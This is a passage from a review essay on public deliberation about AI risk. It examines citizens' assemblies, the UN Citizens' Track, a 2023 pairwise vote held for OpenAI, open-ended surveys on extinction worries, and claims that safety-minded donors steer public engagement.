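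| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Differs by round | Over 10,000 in over 70 countries, six rounds | Includes AI acting for people and AI consciousness | Rounds meant to draw out fears in general |
| Paris consultations, before February 2025 | What should the summit do? | Citizens and experts | Safety standards, education, environment, public-interest uses | Nearest point is thresholds for oversight |

Remits are now much broader than those of the British exercises held before 2023. A Belgian panel member could have raised extinction without straying from the question. Even so, organizers have not given catastrophic risk its own session or recommendation in any of these cases, with the possible exception of the Paris thresholds. There is evidence that agendas moved to generative AI and partly to global governance, but very little that they moved from present harms to catastrophic risk.

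There are exceptions outside the table. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked members of the American public to rank the risks of AI. Some organisations that worry about catastrophic risk have paid for their own exercises. But these exercises did not become the usual model for governments, research institutes or Meta.

Slow planning might explain the agenda of Meta's 2023 forum, because a deliberative poll in four countries takes months to prepare and the Center for AI Safety's statement was only five months old. It cannot explain the agenda of an assembly held in November 2025. Ignorance of the debate does not explain the agendas either. O'Keeffe knew about claims of existential risk and treated them as company rhetoric, and the Belgian ministry picked AI because everyone was talking about it. The publicity of 2023 evidently helped make AI a popular subject for deliberation,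 but other considerations decided which AI issues participants discussed.

One of these considerations is whether officials want to hear from the public at all. In Britain, a parliamentary committee recommended more public dialogue on AI in 2016, but O'Keeffe finds no such language in the government's 2024 policy announcements.

As with the earlier exercises, participants may have discussed extinction even if the published results don't mention it, and a better test would need many more cases. In July 2026 researchers released the PAVE Case Book, which covers more than 80 participatory exercises on AI over five years. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that these exercises involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries. Researchers could sort the cases by date and count how many had each risk on their agendas, although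 the count may not be representative, because organizers who document their work well may differ from those who don't.

### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation.

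The UN had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is weak evidence that people outside government had taken up the concerns of Bletchley. Those who write to the UN about AI are a small and unusually interested group, they had not deliberated together, and "safety" again covers everything from unsafe products to extinction.

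A group of researchers and campaigners used the occasion to launch the Citizens' Track on AI Governance, which aims to connect public deliberation with international decisions. They had been working towards it since at least mid-2024, when Connected by Data held workshops on options for a global citizens' assembly on AI. Davies drew on the workshops for the report *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), by Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, also proposes that communities around the world hold their own assemblies, and that international bodies create "docking points", where leaders must hear, consider and engage with the assemblies' conclusions.

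Suppose assemblies in Nairobi and Leeds both decide that somebody outside a company should be able to shut down its AI system. Today the Nairobi assembly might send its conclusions to a city council that has no power over the company, and the Leeds assembly might publish a report that few people read. With a docking point, the organizers of the next UN dialogue would receive both sets of conclusions, give them time on the programme and reply. This would remove one reason for narrow agendas, because a local convenor could ask an assembly about matters beyond its commissioner's powers and have somewhere to send the answer. It would not give the UN power to shut anything down.

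The plan gives neither kind of risk more weight. Davies and colleagues warn that AI may become "misaligned with public interest, human rights, sustainable development and safety". AI safety researchers use "misaligned" for a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Davies and colleagues apply the idea more widely, to government policy as well as AI models, and it could cover either discrimination or loss of control.

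The materials given to community assemblies will matter more than the plan to hold them. At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) described a goal of hundreds of assemblies feeding into the next UN dialogue, and it intended to supply help with facilitation and "specific content" for discussions of AI. In September, the organizers held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit, according to the website of the Citizens' Track on AI. Few community groups can write their own briefing on AI, so many will use whatever the toolkit contains. If it covers jobs, schools and deepfakes but not systems that escape control, hundreds of assemblies will start without material on that risk. A toolkit built around extinction would also fail a group that wants to discuss a local employer's software.

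It is also uncertain whether the assemblies will take place. The project had seed funding from the Swiss foreign ministry, the University of Sheffield and two other bodies, but at the end of July it had no dedicated budget for its next steps. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques.

No citizens' jury, assembly or public dialogue on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, appears to have taken place by early October 2026. A small or local one could have gone unnoticed, but a government or large institute would probably have announced one. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) comes closest, proposing a citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most advanced systems.

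## Do lay participants raise catastrophic risk when the agenda is open?

When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, usually 2% to 7% of them raise catastrophic risk. Far more say they are concerned about it when a questionnaire mentions it first. In 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked a list of priorities that they could add to, and AI takeover came in the middle, above bias and job losses.

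None of this evidence comes from a group that both set its own agenda and deliberated at length. Individuals wrote the open-ended responses quickly and alone, and the groups that deliberated discussed topics organizers had chosen. Some convenors begin by collecting participants' worries, as the People's Panel on AI did on its first day, but this open stage is only the start of the programme.

### A thousand Americans complete a sentence

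For two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about AI for OpenAI to consider, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The sample matched the census by age, gender, income and region, and the organizers told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had published its extinction statement shortly before, so the subject was in the news. As a "committed audience", OpenAI agreed to meet some of the participants and respond to the findings, but not to adopt them.

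On the online platform All Our Ideas, participants chose between two endings to a sentence about making AI safe, which began "I want to make sure". They could also submit their own endings for others to vote on.

The organizers wanted results that OpenAI could use to design evaluations, which test whether a model behaves in dangerous or undesirable ways. So they planned their seed statements around the type of harm, the people it affects, and who should measure and reduce it. One seed statement was "The language model does not pretend to be human". After moderation, the pool held 136 statements, 92 from the organizers and 44 from participants.

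Participants wrote all five of the most successful statements. In the top one, a participant wanted people to fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and called overreliance on something they don't understand "a huge concern". The second was a call for sufficient regulation. Participants had written fewer than a third of the statements, so if authorship had made no difference, they would have had about a one in 330 chance of taking all five top places. Citizens Foundation, the platform's operator, concludes in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) that the public expanded an expert agenda instead of just approving it. That is fair for the top of the ranking, but none of the five statements is about AI escaping human control.

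### What a Priority Score measures

The platform ranks statements by their ratio of wins to losses, which the Collective Intelligence Project calls the Priority Score. The published scores run from 20 to 67, so they are probably rough percentages of contests won. On that reading, a statement with a score of 67 won about two contests for every one it lost.

As a hypothetical example of what such a score can hide, suppose 100 people each see three statements once, each time paired with another statement chosen at random.

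| Ending | Voters who would choose it over anything | Other voters who choose it this time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies test models before release | 0 | 60 of 100 | 60 |
| Nobody builds AI that people cannot shut down | 30 | 5 of 70 | 35 |
| Chatbots answer in complete sentences | 0 | 35 of 100 | 35 |

The statements about shutdown and complete sentences have the same score, although 30 people think the shutdown statement matters more than anything else and nobody feels strongly about complete sentences. Each vote counts equally, whether the voter is terrified or has only a slight preference. This stops a small, passionate group from taking over the ranking, but it makes the method a poor way to find out whether such a group exists. If a minority of the public is very afraid of extinction, its statements will probably end up in the lower half of the list.

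A statement's score also depends on the statements it is compared with. Even if people care a great deal about everything in the pool, the average statement wins only half its comparisons. A score of 35 therefore means that when voters had to choose, they picked the other statement about two times in three, not that 35% of Americans agree with the statement and 65% disagree.

### Takeover in sixth place

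The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average Priority Score. It classed four of them as ways of dealing with risk and the other 11 as types of risk. The table gives the top nine.

| Rank | Category | What it covers | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Whether people can monitor and control AI systems | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Whether people know how the systems work | 5 |
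| 3 | Governance | Regulation, transparency, company accountability | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, surveillance, disinformation, weapons | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | Systems that take over or develop survival instincts | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies, arms races, open-source models | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Bias and unequal treatment | 14 |
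| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy, the environment | 21 |

Advanced AI ranked third among the types of risk, above the categories that include bias, jobs and privacy (eleventh), which were the main subjects of most juries and dialogues held before 2023. This result is evidence against the idea that lay people regard takeover as a distraction from more serious problems. But the calculations are rough. The category sizes add up to 166, so the project must have counted some statements more than once, and one unpopular statement can noticeably change an average over ten.

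The statement closest to the extinction debate, "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons", scored 35, third from the bottom. The two statements below it were demands for less restriction, one to abolish regulations and let AI "run wild", the other to let models speak as freely as people do.

However, the low score may be due as much to the statement's wording as to the fear it expresses. The statement joins a claim about danger to a particular remedy, so a voter who thinks AI could kill millions but doubts that nuclear rules would suit software has reason to reject it. It also completes the sentence badly, since the result is a wish to "make sure" that AI models are dangerous. Small changes of wording had large effects elsewhere in the ranking, where a statement against spreading misinformation came eighth and one against using AI for disinformation came thirty-fifth.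 The position of one awkwardly worded statement is therefore weak evidence about the public's view of catastrophic risk.

The three highest categories all concern ways of dealing with risk, and the project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific danger. The wording of the question encouraged this result, because asking people what they want to make sure of invites safeguards more than fears. A vote for a general safeguard also doesn't show which danger the voter had in mind. Someone afraid of biased hiring software and someone afraid of extinction could both vote for sufficient regulation.

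Catastrophic risk also appeared in more than one category. Misuse covered making weapons, including biological ones. Oversight, which came first, covered whether people can control AI systems and how far these systems act independently of human input. This is close to the definition of loss of control used here, although someone thinking of hospital software could equally make a statement about oversight.

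The advice to OpenAI did not fully follow the ranking. The project's appendix suggests testing models for power-seeking behaviour, but none of its six main recommendations concerns takeover. One calls for tests of overreliance, including long-term studies of how AI affects people's thinking, although the category for effects on thinking ranked only twelfth. The top-ranked statement was about overreliance, and participants discussed it at length with OpenAI afterwards, which explains the choice. The project may also have considered advanced AI better covered by existing policies, since it noted that Anthropic's safety policy already included warning other companies about systems that can replicate on their own. In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation.

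### Seeds and deletions

Participants could have ranked takeover sixth even if none of them had raised it, because organizers wrote 68% of the statements in the pool. If the ten statements on advanced AI were typical, organizers wrote about seven of them. The Collective Intelligence Project published its seed statements and the list of statements in each category, so the organizers' statements can be separated from the participants'. That separation is needed before the sixth-place ranking can be used as evidence of spontaneous concern. The statement about nuclear weapons probably came from a participant, since the organizers wrote their seeds to fit the sentence.

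Seeding also makes it hard to interpret a lack of submissions on a topic. Suppose a participant is worried about takeover and sees a seed statement about it among her first few pairs. She has little reason to write her own, and if she does, the moderators may delete it as a duplicate. So even if no participant had submitted a statement about takeover, some might still have been worried about it. To find out what people raise unprompted, an organizer has to ask them before showing them any statements.

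The moderators set rules in advance for removing statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to act on. Their example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." It was reasonable to exclude this from a list of possible evaluations, because no test of a model would satisfy someone who thinks the model should not exist. But the organizers could have left it in the vote and still excluded it from the recommendations.

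Deleting the call to ban AI removed the most restrictive option from the ranking but kept the least restrictive, the demand to abolish regulation. People who wanted no AI at all had to vote for the closest remaining statement, perhaps the one about nuclear weapons or the one about sufficient regulation. The low score for nuclear-style rules would be easier to interpret if the ban had also been scored. The deleted statement doesn't mention extinction, and its author may have objected to AI for religious or economic reasons, but it still belonged in the debate about catastrophic risk because a ban is one of the proposed responses.

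### Worries in people's own words

Some researchers have asked people to write down harms without giving them a list. *Particip-AI*, by Mun, Jiang and colleagues, surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited online for a mix of ages and ethnic groups. Respondents read about "Tech-X", which resembled the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a system five to ten years ahead with expert knowledge and connections to the internet and other devices. Each person chose one task that AI would change drastically, such as medical research or translation, and described what could happen if people misused AI for it and what could happen if AI failed at it.

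The questions did not mention extinction, but about 17 people (5.8%) raised it in their answers about misuse, and six (2.0%) did so in their answers about failure. One respondent wrote of the "human race eliminated by machines". In the answers about misuse, more people mentioned lost jobs or income (16.3%), manipulation (12.9%) and misinformation (12.5%). Distrust in institutions, which the abstract highlights as a harm that lay people noticed, came up in those answers exactly as often as extinction.

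The 5.8% figure is higher than one would expect from respondents thinking about a single task, such as automatic translation, with little obvious connection to the end of humanity. But respondents took a median of 25 minutes to complete the whole survey, and some of these answers may have been jokes. Three researchers coded about a quarter of the answers by hand and used GPT-4 for the rest. GPT-4's agreement with the human coders ranged from moderate to substantial, so the percentages are approximate.

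For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers from more than 90 countries in June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. They see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives in policy and the media.

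The open question went only to researchers, so the survey has no matching figure for the public. O'Donovan and colleagues took the public's view of harms from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, which gave people a list to choose from. The same three harms ranked highest with the public and the researchers: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This is good evidence that the two groups think alike about familiar harms, but it can't show how many lay people would have mentioned extinction without being prompted.

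The 3.4% figure for researchers is the share who put existential risk first, not the share who worry about it, because each person could name only one worry. Only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% named privacy, and few people would conclude that researchers don't care about either. A further 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% the disempowerment of humans. Together with existential risk, these come to about the same as the largest single category, at 10.4% or less because one answer could have several codes. Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% does not tell the full story and that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She still thinks such fears are a small fraction of the whole, and the combined figure supports her.

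Interviews with users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, come closer to asking lay people an open question. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports that the company invited all account holders to an interview over one week in December 2025. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, they were asked what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered and what scared them. AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, which summarizes the results, lists existential risk as a concern for 6.7% of participants, well below loss of mental ability (16.3%), governance (14.7%) and misinformation (13.6%). The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so the results could understate concern by leaving out people who refuse to use AI because they fear it. Even so, 6.7% of the participants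 is more than 5,000 people.

### Three topics and four rings in Munich's dialogues

The Technical University of Munich's Global AI Dialogues gave people much more time to think, in workshops that lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on these workshops about generative AI, which involved 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Small groups chose between education, public services, and arts and culture, and ten of the 14 chose education.

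Each topic came with a question, such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" Participants wrote the direct consequences on sticky notes in a ring around the question, then the consequences of those in a second ring, and so on for up to four rings. When ideas began to run out, the facilitator handed out cards about risks, with examples from systems already in use. The group then voted on which consequences to discuss, judged how likely and serious they were, and worked out who should do what to reach a good future.

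The four rings let participants move from a school to very large consequences. For example, pupils might stop learning to reason without help, adults might then hand over more decisions, and eventually nobody might be able to check the systems that run the country. But a group could keep only what its members voted for, so they would have had to prefer that chain to ones about cheating or unequal access. The cards also directed attention to harms that existing systems had already caused.

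The project later reached 284 people in six countries, some of whom discussed facial recognition and related technologies instead of generative AI. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) sorts the risks of facial recognition and related technologies into misuse and poor governance, inaccuracy, loss of rights, economic risks and environmental risks. For generative AI, it lists conditions such as accessibility, privacy protection, and safety and robustness. It reports no category for takeover or extinction. More than 90% of participants wanted legally binding rules, so the lack of such a category doesn't reflect complacency about AI in general.

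The design does not support the conclusion that people drop catastrophic risk once they have thought about AI for a day. The process was open in that participants could reject the technology, but they could not choose the subject. A German group asked to improve public services had no more reason to bring up extinction than the ICO's jurors had. The vote or the later sorting could also have removed a sticky note about robots taking over. The clearest difference from the survey by Mun and colleagues is that their respondents each wrote alone, so 17 people could mention extinction without having to persuade a group that it was worth the time.

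### Why ready-made questions find more concern

Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, asked the same students open and closed questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap between the open and closed answers. They analysed answers from 273 undergraduates who passed a reading check. One item asked students to state their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words, and others asked how far they agreed with a statement.

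| Concern | Students who wrote it themselves | Students who agreed with a statement about it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 9 (3%) | About 40%, that reducing the risk should be a global priority |
| Inequality | 11 (4%) | About half, that they worry AI will increase it |
| Jobs | 44 (16%) | About 45%, that they worry about their own career plans |

The statement about extinction used the Center for AI Safety's exact wording. Roughly 12 times as many students endorsed it as raised the subject themselves. That gap doesn't by itself show that the question created the concern, because the gap for inequality was also twelvefold, and hardly anyone would call concern about inequality an artefact. Only three students wrote about bias. The gap was smaller for jobs, probably because the students would soon be looking for work.

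The two types of question measure different things. Answers to an open question show what comes to mind first, and people seldom list everything they care about in a text box. The word "generative" may also have made students think of essays and images instead of autonomous systems. Agreeing with a statement takes almost no effort. A student could say that extinction, inequality and jobs all deserved attention without choosing between them, or could form an opinion on the spot to answer the survey.

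The sample limits what one can conclude about the public. Computer science students were overrepresented, and those who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree with the extinction statement. An AI safety student group helped produce the survey, though its members published the low count of free-text answers along with the high rate of agreement.

Closed questions also produce very different results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, includes an American survey in which 12% feared catastrophic outcomes from high-level AI, whereas in polls on losing control of AI about 60% say they are concerned. One reason is that people can be concerned about something they do not expect to happen. For example, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) used a YouGov question in which respondents could say they were very, somewhat, not very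 or not at all concerned that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could answer "somewhat concerned", yet might reasonably never mention the risk when asked for their main worry.

Pairwise voting falls between these extremes, because it presents the subject to people but makes them choose. It doesn't settle the matter either, because another test that made people choose gave a different ranking. Jobs came first and existential risk last of six themes in the message test, whereas takeover ranked above jobs in the exercise for OpenAI. The message test measured what would persuade people to act, while the OpenAI exercise measured what they wanted to make sure of, so people may be concerned about takeover without finding it a good reason to sign a petition.

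### What people mean by losing control

People who say they are afraid of losing control to AI may be thinking of society relying on it to make decisions, rather than of a machine that resists being switched off. After the 2023 vote, the Collective Intelligence Project invited six volunteers from among the participants to a discussion with OpenAI. One said that AI models would eventually be better than people at every decision, and that governments and others would then rely on them, which "will make us lose control over our life". The participant added, "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot."

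In this account the AI system does what the officials want, perhaps very well, so nobody has lost control of it. The speaker objects that other people now use it to decide what happens to them. The project treated the remark as an example of overreliance, along with another participant's fear that people would stop thinking for themselves, as satellite navigation had stopped them memorizing routes.

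In some sources, "loss of control" refers to something more ordinary than AI takeover. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* lists it among the public's three main concerns, with job displacement and privacy. The paper's evidence includes a survey in which people were uncomfortable with devices that seemed autonomous or intrusive, such as smart locks and gadgets that detect emotions. Counting this discomfort as worry about AI takeover would overstate how common that worry is.

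The opposite mistake is also possible, because people who write about present uses sometimes describe the early stages of a larger danger. In the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected, one researcher feared "Making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing whether it was aligned with human interests, which the coders put under alignment and control. Another feared the widespread delegation of important decisions with little human involvement, which they put under "human in the loop". A third mentioned the eventual disempowerment of humans as systems become more capable, which had its own code. The roundtable participant could have said any of the three. The amount of concern about losing control that a study reports depends partly on how its coders classify answers like these.

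A facilitator, unlike a coder, can ask a follow-up question, and the most useful one is probably whether people could take the control back. Suppose the speaker at the roundtable was thinking of an office that decides on disability benefits. If the office keeps experienced staff, and an official can overrule the system or switch it off, claimants may suffer a serious present harm, but the public has not lost control of AI. But suppose every such office has dismissed the people who knew how to decide a claim, and tax offices, hospitals and courts have done the same. Officials could still switch the systems off, but then nobody would receive benefits, treatment or a hearing, so in practice they would not. People could then no longer correct or stop the systems that govern them, even though no machine in this example has a survival instinct or has tried to take over.

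## Do safety-minded sponsors steer public engagement towards extinction?

Few people mention extinction when they describe their own worries about AI, but many say it concerns them when a questionnaire includes it. A sponsor who wanted the public to look frightened could therefore arrange for someone to raise the subject. Critics accuse safety-minded funders of something similar. These funders do pay for public engagement on AI, and some of it openly aims to build support for controlling advanced systems. But there seems to be no documented case of a safety-minded sponsor steering a citizens' jury, assembly or public dialogue towards extinction. In three experiments with 10,800 people, reading about extinction did not consistently reduce worry about present harms.

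### The charge

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Connected by Data coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the signatories calling the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of AI systems whose makers were trying to shape the rules. They contrasted those risks with algorithms that fire workers or profile loan applicants by postcode.

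The signatories objected to the guest list as well as the topics. These are separate objections, since a summit on biased hiring software with the same guests would also have excluded the workers concerned. They also wrote that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, so they were not asking governments to ignore the future. Because the summit was a meeting of governments, companies and invited experts, the letter is evidence about what officials discuss among themselves, not about public engagement.

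The editors of *Nature* had made a similar demand earlier in 2023, in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though its committee did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also accuses wealthy people in the global North of using existential risk to attract investment "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere.

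AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a fuller case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Longtermists often compare options by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future and that a research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The grant then saves a million lives in expectation, so it ranks above a law that would protect 100,000 people from discrimination now. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are only experts' personal judgements, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to estimate them, and that the calculation cannot account for rights.

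This is a good objection to a funder who allocates money by that sum alone. It is weaker against a jury that discusses extinction, because jurors don't have to accept the sum. They can decide that a right outweighs a large number, or that a probability nobody can check should count for little.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers that arise indirectly. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracies until governments could no longer cooperate against existential threats. They acknowledge that showing that this bias exists would take empirical research.

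Academic critics add that speculation is already affecting policy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. One paper, for example, supposes that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. They think such speculation makes it harder to regulate present harms, and point to a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. The review provides good evidence that part of the academic literature is weak, but little evidence that anyone neglected present harms as a result, since the European Union adopted its AI Act the year after the speech, with rules on recruitment software and biometric surveillance.

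### Does fear of extinction help AI companies?

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel between "Ethics" and "Alignment", deliberately simplified versions of the ethics-minded and the safety-minded. According to the paper, talk of existential risk can benefit companies by influencing regulation in their favour, making their jobs sound important to recruits, and persuading investors that the technology will be extremely powerful. Researchers and campaigners may therefore promote corporate interests without meaning to. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because profits continue if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

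However, many of the measures that safety-minded groups want would cost companies a great deal. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked them to stop training their most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, which Bareis and colleagues criticise for its alarmist framing. By their own account, the bill, which the governor rejected, would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. A company might welcome vague talk about the end of the world and still oppose such a bill.

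Some of the AI industry's allies think that talk of extinction harms the industry. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI at the time, accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign against "Godlike" AI. Open Philanthropy is a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for American pessimism. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the effect of donations. Fortune printed a reply that the foundation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realizing its benefits.

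The jury that DeepMind paid for seems to have calmed fears of extinction, and neither Meta's forum on chatbots nor the 2023 vote held for OpenAI produced an agenda focused on extinction. This counts against the idea that companies spread the fear wherever they can, since their own deliberative exercises would be an obvious place to do it. Companies could still benefit from the fear through investors and lawmakers, because that doesn't require a jury.

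### Who has paid for what

Critics who say that safety-minded sponsors steer public engagement towards extinction would have to show that these sponsors pay for the engagement, that it centres on extinction, and that it shifts people's views or attention. The payments are easy to confirm because the funders publish their grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants on behalf of donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main private funders of AI safety work. The table lists some grants that the fund and the Future of Life Institute have recommended to organisations concerned with public opinion or participation.

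| Donor | Recipient | Year | Amount | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Collective Intelligence Project | 2023 | $150,000 | Deliberation |
| Tallinn | Collective Intelligence Project | 2024 | $500,000 | Public input on AI |
| Tallinn | AI & Democracy Foundation | 2025 and 2026 | $533,000 | Democratic governance of AI |
| Tallinn | AI Objectives Institute | 2026 | $312,000 | Tools for collecting opinions |
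| Tallinn | AI Policy Institute | 2025 | $1,635,000 | Polls and advocacy |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz | PauseAI Global | 2026 | $1,497,000 | Campaign for a pause |
| Tallinn | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 2026 | $807,000 | Journalism |

The grants in the first four rows total about $1.5 million, and those in the last three total about $3.9 million. The list is incomplete, but safety-minded donors seem to have put more money into polls, campaigns and journalism than into deliberation. Most of these grants are for general support, so some of the money in the first four rows probably paid for work other than public participation.

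A campaign does nothing wrong by arguing for a pause, but signing its petition or answering a poll is not deliberation.

Organisations such as NHS England, the Belgian foreign ministry and Meta, rather than safety-minded donors, sponsored most of the deliberative exercises whose sponsor is known. Among the convenors described so far, only the Collective Intelligence Project has a documented grant for deliberation from a safety-minded donor.

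Ethics-minded groups have wealthy backers too. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that Humanity AI, a group of donors, gave $500,000 to the AI Now Institute, which signed the open letter. The two sides may not receive comparable sums overall, though according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, safety-minded people sometimes dispute that there is an imbalance. Loi and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, but that research funding has little bearing on what jurors discuss.

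Loi and colleagues also point to a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, which placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that donors can reach a lawmaker's staff, but not that Katz changed Heinrich's priorities. Lobbying of this sort also bypasses the public, so it would be a strange way to steer public engagement.

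### Do the grants come with an extinction agenda?

The strongest evidence of a sponsor's agenda is the Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a grant programme worth up to $5 million that took applications in early 2025. The Institute wanted applicants to "engage and organize support for AI safety at a grassroots level", and its examples included large-scale protests. It said it was unlikely to fund projects "dismissive of the enormous implications and risks" of increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI.

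The Institute calls this movement building, and the condition is reasonable for that purpose. It would be improper on a citizens' jury, because jurors must be free to decide that a risk deserves little attention.

The projects the Future of Life Institute funded are much more varied than the condition suggests. Its *2025 Grants* summarises 14, of which three are plainly about the most powerful systems, including one that seeks an international moratorium. About half concern workers, children, artists or the power of large companies. One mobilises trade unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI, and another investigates parents' concerns about how their children use it. There is also an awareness project on the relationship between large technology companies and governments. A funder that only wanted to win support could have good tactical reasons for this variety, given the advice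 to campaign on jobs and children instead of extinction. The safety-minded campaign would then be using present harms to win support, not drawing attention away from them.

Tallinn's giving is also broader than critics suggest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that 12 people recommended how to spend his money that year, in a main track, a "Fairness Track" and a "Freedom Track". In 2025 the fund recommended $170,000 for a Cornell University laboratory that works on responsible AI.

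For deliberative exercises, the best test is how the Collective Intelligence Project used its money. The Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023), an October grant notice, states that the $150,000 was for the project's Alignment Assemblies, which collect public input on AI. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes OpenAI's partnership with the project to pilot them. The notice appeared about four months after the OpenAI vote, so the grant may have come too late to influence it. The later Global Dialogues included rounds on AI agents and AI consciousness. A donor interested in advanced AI might prefer those subjects to privacy or hiring, but neither AI agents nor AI consciousness is about extinction.

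The Collective Intelligence Project says it runs entirely on charitable donations and does not currently accept commercial funding. This protects it from AI companies' influence but makes it more dependent on a small group of philanthropists, some of whom worry about extinction. A convenor in that position might choose topics that its donors like without being told to. General-support grants leave no record of such influence, so outsiders could detect it only by comparing the convenor's topics with those of similar organisations that have different donors.

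### Does hearing about extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with paid participants from the research platform Prolific, balancing the samples for gender and political ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part more than once.

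Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

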